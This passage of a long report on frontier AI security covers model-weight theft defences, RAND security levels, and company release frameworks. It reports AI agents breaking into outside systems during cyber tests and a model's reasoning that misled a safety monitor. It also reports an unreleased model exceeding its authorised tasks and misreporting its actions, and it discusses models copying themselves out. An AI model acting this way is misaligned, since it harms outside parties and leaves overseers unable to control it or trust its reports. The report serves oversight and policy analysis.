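Both readings are partly right. The faulty set-ups explain how most of the models reached outsiders, but not why a model that had found an open connection went on to attack. Fixing only the set-ups would be a poor solution, because many customers need agents that can use the internet. Released products have more protection than the tested models had. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. But some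 approved partners use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so they depend more on the model's own restraint.

### Counting the test as a risk

A test can now harm people who have no connection to it, so developers should assess the test as well as the model. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer doing 100,000 similar runs a year could expect about four harmful ones. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and its rate was one in 12. The difference suggests the danger depends heavily on what a model can reach, although the models and tasks also differed.

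Before a test, the developer can ask what the model might reach if the sandbox failed, what it might try if the task proved impossible, and who would notice. Using another AI model as a monitor is only a partial safeguard. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

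Testing less would not make the models safer. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly, and the company learned this only by studying what the model had done in a cyber test. Its checks now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Old records may also contain more cases. Anthropic didn't discover the January incident with Opus 4.6 until August.

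## How do developers protect model weights from theft and tampering?

When agents broke into outside systems in 2026, their developers could still stop them. OpenAI halted all work with its research model, and Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations. Neither step would have stopped a stolen copy, because a thief who has the weights can run and retrain the model outside the developer's control.

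Model weights are attractive to thieves because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: data, computing power and research (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those models are old, but stealing a model still saves the thief most of the cost.

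The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. An engineer can memorise a model's design, however, and many colleagues need to know it. Far fewer people need to read the weights, which is partly why RAND concentrated on them.

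### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and looked for real cases of each kind of attack. It listed 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and forgotten copies on badly protected servers. Others involve bribed employees, compromised suppliers, wiretaps or an armed break-in.

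A strong defence against one route doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, so excellent software security won't help if an employee takes a bribe. Eight of the routes are probably too difficult for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for state agencies. A company that has planned only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defined a security level for each. The table gives examples of what each level adds to the one below.

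| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, regular updates |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
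| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 mostly requires applying good ordinary practice everywhere. At SL3, the company must also assume that an attacker may be on its staff. At SL4, it must build its most important protections into hardware because it can no longer trust software alone for them. At SL5, it must put security well ahead of keeping the model available. For example, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

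RAND intended the measures as a guide, not a standard that a company could pass. A company could implement every SL3 measure and still leave an insecure copy of the weights somewhere. RAND's experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company's claim to have reached SL4 would therefore depend heavily on whose judgement it used.

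### How the main measures work

The simplest protection is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must get the number of people with access down to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software can ease this conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy the weights file.

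Requiring two people to approve access to the weights means that one corrupt or deceived employee can't grant it alone. Anthropic (2026) still displays the plans it published in October 2024, under which nobody has permanent, high-level access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee must give a reason, use a physical security key and get approval. The plans also include fake weights as bait, which set off an alarm if an intruder opens them.

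Developers can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data leaves their servers, because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes. But servers that answer customers mostly send out text. A group of servers writing 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs only 40 kilobytes a second. If outgoing data were limited to that rate, copying the weights would take about 19 months.

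RAND's experts disagreed about such limits more than about most measures. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Either view could be right, depending on the work. Training is harder to limit than serving customers because it can involve moving huge amounts of data between sites. A large customer service also runs on many groups of servers, so the company has to control their combined output.

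Encryption protects stored files, but ordinary computers have to decrypt a model to run it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted two years later ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all their proposals and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

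At the higher security levels, a company also guards its data centres, searches for hidden devices and keeps phones away from the equipment. It vets and monitors staff too, which is uncomfortable in a research company where people are used to sharing their work. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

### Tampering needs less access than theft

RAND's levels are about theft, and some of the same measures work poorly against tampering. Limits on outgoing data can hinder a thief, who has to copy terabytes out, but they do little to stop a saboteur, who may need to introduce only a small change. They also do little to keep out planted documents like those that Souly and colleagues tested.

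Two-person approval protects against both theft and tampering. Developers can also require a digital signature on any code that runs near the weights, and regularly compare their systems with a trusted copy. Records of training help investigators find out who changed what. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to keep central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and to have AI search them for signs of interference. One reason not to rely on AI alone for this is that Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor.

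Incoming data is the hardest part to secure. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that developers hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it. But they concede that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a developer could follow their draft standard and still train on poisoned data.

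### Is SL5 possible?

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. In this design, some connections can physically carry data in only one direction, and engineers mathematically verify key components.

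Such a centre is less flexible because it has few connections, fixed software and tight limits on who can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. It would suit an agency that runs the same model for months better than a laboratory that changes its models every day.

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force are trying to make SL5 work for such laboratories. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, and its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. In their document, they thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, though this doesn't mean those staff endorse it. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026.

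The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. To withstand it, the developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in even more isolated enclaves inside that network, each within a single building. The buildings would follow US government rules for facilities that hold secret intelligence, and only people with the highest of five staff clearances could enter the protected areas unescorted.

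Several parts of this plan may not work. The authors doubt that private companies can vet people as thoroughly as a government can. They are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links from a leading state. If it can't, large amounts of data would have to be moved between sites on encrypted physical media, and training one model across several sites might become impossible. Current chips also fall short, because the protected memory on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks.

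Custom buildings and chips take years to develop, so the task force wants companies to prepare before they need SL5. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because Anthropic's roadmap describes AI that can automate the work of large research teams as plausible by early 2027, and the draft standard lists companies approaching that point among the main users of SL5.

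Standards for lower security levels are also in preparation. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop on data-centre security, with talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework from CAISI. That month it also released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft examines threats and gaps and proposes basic measures, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

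### What the companies promise

Google is the most explicit about which security level goes with which ability. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels as goals without adopting RAND's lists of measures. It adds its own level, 2+, which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this raised the company's standard for misuse risks.

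| Ability the model has reached | Recommended level | Google's reason for not going higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps low- or medium-resourced groups with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | The groups it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Significantly helps with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Society can adapt and automate its defences, and more security would slow innovation |
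| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would be slower, and social defences might work |
| Has substantially accelerated AI development | 3 | The gain would come from whole systems, so weights alone are worth less |
| Can fully automate AI research teams at a similar cost | 4 | None given; Google accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial |

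Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A small terrorist group would struggle to rob Google, but it could get the weights if a criminal syndicate stole them and then sold or published them. Google says that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging. The argument about cyberattacks depends on how quickly defenders can act, and it is less reassuring given the evidence that many devices go months without a security fix. Google also acknowledges that state agencies might want such a model, and 2+ isn't meant to stop them.

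Google stresses that its recommendations are of limited use unless the whole industry follows them, because an attacker can steal an equally capable model from a developer that guards it poorly. The framework therefore lets Google accept a lower security level than recommended if that level matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is based on a similar argument. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever competitors did. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Its plans include keeping or improving its current protections, known as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, or that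 could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these recommendations if other companies don't, because careful companies would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace of development.

That is a real problem, but every company can use the same argument. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover much more than security and predate the 2026 versions, but their complaint about phrases such as "as appropriate" still applies to much of what companies promise about weights.

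ASL-3 also doesn't require protection against some insiders. Before May 2025, it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders working for a state. ASL-3 is therefore hard to equate with RAND's SL3, which includes insider threats.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or is expected to reach, the "Critical" level, even if nobody outside the company will use it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September and has since described how it isolates its training systems, mainly to stop models from getting out. Some of those barriers should also help protect against theft, but OpenAI hasn't tied them to a RAND security level.

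Other companies make less detailed commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. In 2025, xAI aimed to prevent theft by motivated non-state attackers. In its 2025 policy, Meta limited access to its riskiest models to a small group of experts. It also promised protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, and the commercial condition gives it wide discretion.

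Promises don't show how secure the companies are now, and outsiders have only estimates. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at about SL3 overall. Neither estimate comes from a published audit. According to the essay, Anthropic has at least one of the measures on the SL4 list, allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does so through its network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

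### The record of thefts and leaks

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and nothing made public since then appears to change that. But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both leaks apparently came through people with legitimate access, so stronger defenses against hackers would not have prevented them.

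The more recent incidents involved information about models, or access to them:

- **OpenAI, 2023:** A hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.
- **Anthropic, March 2026:** A badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company had planned to announce it.
- **Anthropic, later in March:** The company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent.
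- **Anthropic, April 2026:** An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, on the day the company launched its limited release.

The source code was for the software around the model, so a rival could study how Anthropic had built its agent but couldn't run Claude without the weights. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model, but there is no report that they copied it, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

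Still, these were basic mistakes, and the essay cites them as evidence of weak security in general. That is a fair warning, but the systems that hold weights may be much better protected than a publishing system. Code and research ideas are harder to lock away than weights because so many staff use them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to each company to weigh an idea's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

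The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the public never heard about the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of. A careful thief would also have good reason to keep the theft secret and use the model privately.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, bypasses all the protections on the weight file. It usually produces an imperfect copy, but the copier needs only an account. RAND lists distillation among the ways to get at a model's weights, although its experts were very uncertain how well such AI-specific methods would work.

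A developer can limit how many questions each account can ask, look for suspicious patterns in the questions, and reveal less about how the model reached an answer. RAND includes per-account limits at SL3. These limits work poorly when someone spreads the questions over many accounts, as Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of doing in February 2026. Looking for patterns across accounts is more promising, but a company that sells access to its model can't block every heavy user.

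Restricting a model to staff or a few vetted customers makes distillation much harder. This is one reason a model may be best protected before its release, when few people can query it.

### Guarding models that stay inside the company

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies start by protecting the models they use internally. Some of these are more capable than any model on sale. Some have no safeguards because staff use them in safety tests, so a thief would not have to remove safeguards first, as they would with a public model. Others have been deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the results. Internal models may also have access to the systems that train their successors.

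Under the proposal, each company would list every internal model, including altered versions of public ones. An automated check would then pick out those that need a full risk assessment. Any model that posed more risk than the company's best public one would get protection against at least the attackers in RAND's SL4 class. OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models does part of this, but according to the essay, it misses internal models that nobody has tested and those that are riskier than the public product but below the "Critical" threshold.

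Internal models should be easier to isolate in one respect, since no customer has to reach them over the internet. The draft SL5 standard relies on this, assuming that the value of the most advanced models will increasingly come from research inside the company. But researchers examine, alter and retrain these models every day, so tight security would slow down the company's most important work.

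The main objection to the higher security levels is that they would slow research. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could run code next to the weights only after someone had tested and signed it, so a small experiment that now takes an afternoon might have to wait for approval. Anthropic wrote in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It postponed the first phase of its more ambitious security projects from May to September so that staff could work on many ordinary improvements, most of which it aims to finish by July 2027.

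OpenAI's recent experience weakens the objection somewhat. After its models escaped, the company moved its frontier training off the live internet and still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. SL5 requires much more than cutting off the internet, and OpenAI says its stricter rules have slowed releases. But OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can accept more isolation than they had planned for, at least after something has gone wrong.

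The essay recommends asking staff which restrictions they could work under, since researchers who find a system unbearable may leave or look for ways around it. Applying the strictest rules only to the riskiest internal models would leave most research unaffected and let the company learn how burdensome those rules are before it has to apply them everywhere.

Developers have to stop internal models from getting out as well as stop attackers from getting in. An agent running inside the company is already an insider, and OpenAI's agents have found ways out that nobody had planned. The first draft of the SL5 standard mentions models that might copy themselves out, but leaves measures specific to them for a later version. Many defences against human thieves should still help, particularly limits on outgoing data, because a model copying itself out would have to move the same terabytes.

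## What must happen inside a company before a model is released?

Safety frameworks cover the protection of weights and also specify how a company tests a new model, which safeguards the model needs if it turns out to be good at hacking, and who may approve its release. These rules grew out of voluntary promises to governments.

### From pledges to policies

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to have both their own staff and outsiders test the security of their AI systems before release. Another nine companies joined over the following year. The pledge didn't specify how hard the testers should try or what a company should do with a bad result, so a company could release a model it had found dangerous without breaking its commitment on testing.

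Some companies began to fill that gap themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes how the framework limited both development and release according to a model's risk level. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower.

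Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do something similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they agreed not to develop or release it at all. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

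The Seoul commitments went further than the White House pledge because they tied test results to consequences. But each company chose its own thresholds and reported on its own progress. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document", and it published a substantially different version two months later.

### Who approves a release

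The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest chain of decisions. Staff test a new model and report on what it can do. If it has reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, they also report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and can recommend release or ask for more work. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

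OpenAI can't release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical also needs these safeguards during development. OpenAI can still release models with either rating, as it did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both rated Critical. The important judgement was therefore whether the safeguards were good enough.

The table compares the four companies' rules for cybersecurity. Microsoft's entries describe its framework of February 2025.

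| Company | When it tests | What a dangerous result requires | Who decides | What it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Before releasing a frontier model, and for major agents used only by staff | Sufficient safeguards before release; for Critical models, during development too | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A system card |
| Anthropic | Before release, with wider risk reports at intervals | No fixed cyber threshold; safeguards depend on comparison with earlier models | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | System cards and risk reports |
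| Google DeepMind | Regularly, with early-warning tests meant to leave a safety margin | An approved safety case before general release | A corporate governance body | Model cards and framework reports |
| Microsoft | A quick screen during and after initial training and before release, then deeper tests if needed | Safeguards that bring the risk down to medium or low | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Information on abilities, limits and risk rating |

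Microsoft's quick screen uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, to decide which models need deeper tests. This saves effort, but the screen could miss a smaller model trained specifically to hack.

Everyone who makes these decisions works for the company. The strongest check at OpenAI is probably the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the committee belongs to the non-profit that oversees the business, and that the business's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. The coalition writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to halt a release. The doubt is reasonable, because it is hard to know how well such a power works until somebody has used it against management's wishes.

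### Promises loosened and tightened

OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a clause that lets the company "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and then announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

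The clause is narrower than the headline suggests because of its conditions, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Like Google's rule on weight security, the clause could also let several companies lower their standards together.

Some later changes made the rules stricter. In September 2025, Google extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In December 2025, OpenAI announced an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. Planning this way gives staff time to build safeguards before a test shows they are needed, and it reduces the damage if a test underestimates the model.

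In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back regardless of what its competitors did, and in return promised regular public reports on the risks from its models. Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning but have less assurance that it would hold back.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was again revising its Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold. The 2025 version had left the detailed safeguards for Critical models to be worked out later, so OpenAI was writing them when it already had a model that might need them. That made it harder to be impartial about how strict they should be. Still, the changes it announced that month, including much heavier monitoring, made its practice stricter.

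### Making the case for safety

A safety case requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough to release. In an ordinary release review, by contrast, staff may look for evidence that the model is dangerous and approve the release if they don't find enough.

According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI typically rest on one of three arguments:

- **Inability:** The model can't do the harmful thing.
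- **Control:** The model could do it, but safeguards would prevent the harm.
- **Alignment:** The model is unlikely to try.

The simplest argument for releasing a weak model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, and the developer can support this by showing that the model fails hacking tests. The developer of GPT-6 Astra can no longer argue this, because the model has written working exploits for previously unknown flaws. A developer of such a model has to show that its safeguards hold against determined attackers, that the model behaves well when it isn't being monitored, or both. These claims are harder to support because attackers who adapt their methods often beat safeguards that looked strong, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

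Google's framework applies safety cases mainly to releases, while OpenAI wants them for training runs too. OpenAI's guidelines, from September 2026, cover technical safeguards, how staff manage a run, and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

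The leaders in charge of a run would also be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. This may matter as much as the veto, which is of little use if nobody who holds it wants to use it. Someone whose career depends on finishing a model on time has a strong reason to approve it.

OpenAI also wants to be able to trace everything it has used a misaligned model for, so that it can undo the effects. For example, a model might help write training exercises or grade another model's answers. If staff later found that the first model had been cheating, they would need to know which exercises and grades to discard.

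OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice in September and expected to change them. Full safety cases remain its aim.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

Under the rules OpenAI described in November, the company reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before public release. The first review matters because a model that helps staff may work with real code and confidential files.

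OpenAI paused access to its long-running model when staff use exposed new failures. It turned the failures into tests, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, since an action might look harmless by itself. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it. It restored access only after making these changes, again to a limited group.

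The episode suggests that staff use is a valuable test if the company limits access and is willing to withdraw the model. Staff use also exposes employees and the company's own systems to the model's risks first.

Most of this goes beyond what OpenAI has written for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document on legal requirements, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The reviews between research and staff use are therefore largely company policy, which OpenAI can change.

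### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the fullest account, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was better than its predecessor in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what work it had done. According to the Journal, the tests also found more deception than in the previous model. In some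 cases, Astra didn't accurately disclose actions it had taken.

Both faults matter for cybersecurity. An agent that exceeds its authority might attack a system its user never meant it to touch. If it then misreports what it did, the user may not find out in time to limit the damage. OpenAI had seen that exceeding authority could lead to such an attack when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

After that incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the product, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

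The decision shows that internal testing can stop a release, even when the timing is inconvenient. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference, where it has often introduced new products. The company rejected the model because of how it behaved. The model's hacking ability doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since OpenAI had already released one model rated Critical and would release another in November.

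It is less clear that a published rule stopped the release. The cyber thresholds in the Preparedness Framework are based on what a model can do, while Jain's "bar" was about how faithfully the model followed instructions and reported on its work. Jain didn't say what score would have been good enough or who made the final decision, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released about seven weeks later. OpenAI may well have fixed the faults in that time, but it may also have had a strong commercial incentive to believe they were fixed.

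Cancelling the release also didn't necessarily end the model's use. Jain said that development inside the company had to be safe too, but that the "extremely high bar" applied to models OpenAI ships to users.

### Grading twelve frameworks

Most of the published frameworks that METR compared set capability thresholds, commit the company to security for model weights and safeguards for released models, and describe conditions under which the company would stop a release or halt development. They also usually state how often the company tests its models, who is accountable and how the policy can change. METR describes these elements without grading them, so a detailed commitment and a vague one can both count.

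Stelling and colleagues tried to measure the difference in their December 2025 grading of the 12 companies on 65 criteria. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion.

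| Group of criteria | Median company | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8% overall. The peer ceiling is more useful than the individual scores because it addresses the objection that the criteria are impossible to meet. A company could score three times the median by copying its competitors' existing commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow long-established practices from other industries. In risk analysis, even a company that copied the best of its competitors' commitments would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

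Most companies scored near zero on searching for unknown risks. They plan for familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but have no set process for noticing dangers nobody has listed. Companies were also weak on loss of control, where they mostly described research they hoped to do. Those results now look like an early warning, since models from four developers broke into outside systems the following year.

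Every company also scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair a measurable trigger with a measurable response. Under a cyber rule of this kind, a company whose model can take over a certain test network in half of its attempts might have to hold the model back until its safeguards stop 99% of attacks by a specified team. Companies have instead tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which leave room for argument after the results are in.

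The weaknesses in governance affect who can stop a release. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, employees who check whether others follow the rules. Many frameworks also did not make clear who had the final say on important decisions such as pausing development.

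The study has limits, several of which the team acknowledges. It grades documents, so a careful company with a brief policy could score worse than a careless one with a long policy. It mostly checks whether a promise exists, not how good it is, and other graders might have given different scores. The criteria also come from the team's own organisation, SaferAI, which had published its ideal framework earlier that year. A low score therefore means that a company is far from what SaferAI recommends, but it doesn't prove that the company's models are unsafe.

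### Have companies kept their promises?

The evidence that companies keep their voluntary commitments is patchy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored the public conduct of 16 companies against their 2023 pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on their commitment to protect model weights. This may be partly because companies keep their security measures secret. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of those companies may have had good security.

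Deadlines are easier to check. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics said this broke the company's commitments, and Google replied that the first release was experimental. Critics also accused OpenAI of publishing safety reports late, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*. These failures are small compared with releasing a dangerous model, but a report published weeks after a release can't help anyone who wanted to object beforehand.

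Outsiders find it much harder to discover whether a company tested a model thoroughly or followed its own advisers' recommendation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes and rules on publishing the results. Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and there are cooling-off periods.

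This arrangement could provide much better evidence than a system card, because an assessor can ask the people who ran a test what went wrong. It is still a pilot, and OpenAI chose the assessors. It will be more convincing once an assessor has published something that OpenAI would have preferred not to disclose.

### The problem with a rule you can rewrite

A company can change its own rules when they become expensive to follow. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep while no such model exists. The pressure to weaken it comes later, when the company has spent heavily on a model and a competitor is about to release its own. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment and OpenAI's clause about rivals both fit this pattern. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened several commitments without a clear justification.

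But companies do need to revise their frameworks sometimes. The frameworks of 2023 barely covered models that might attack outsiders during a test, and a company that had stuck to them in 2026 would have been less safe. OpenAI wrote its newer rules on training runs in response to incidents that its older rules had failed to prevent. A sensible policy has to allow changes while making it hard to present a weaker promise as an improvement. Companies could do this with fairly little effort by publishing a list of changes with each new version and giving reasons for every promise they weaken.

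Publishing a rule also lets others hold the company to it. Critics noticed OpenAI's clause about rivals because it was in a public document. Under a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's code of practice sets out what a framework has to contain.

Outside rules can bring a risk back into a company's policies after the company has dropped it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. A year later, it included harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote to match the California and EU rules.

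Fining companies for breaking their own promises could, however, encourage them to make vaguer ones. A company that stops 98% of attacks has broken a promise to stop 99%, but it can defend almost any safeguards as "appropriate". A law that enforces companies' own promises therefore needs a minimum standard for what they promise.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its competitors, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

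In a later post, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. Setting the standard for passing could be awkward for OpenAI, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

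## How do companies restrict models that are good at hacking?

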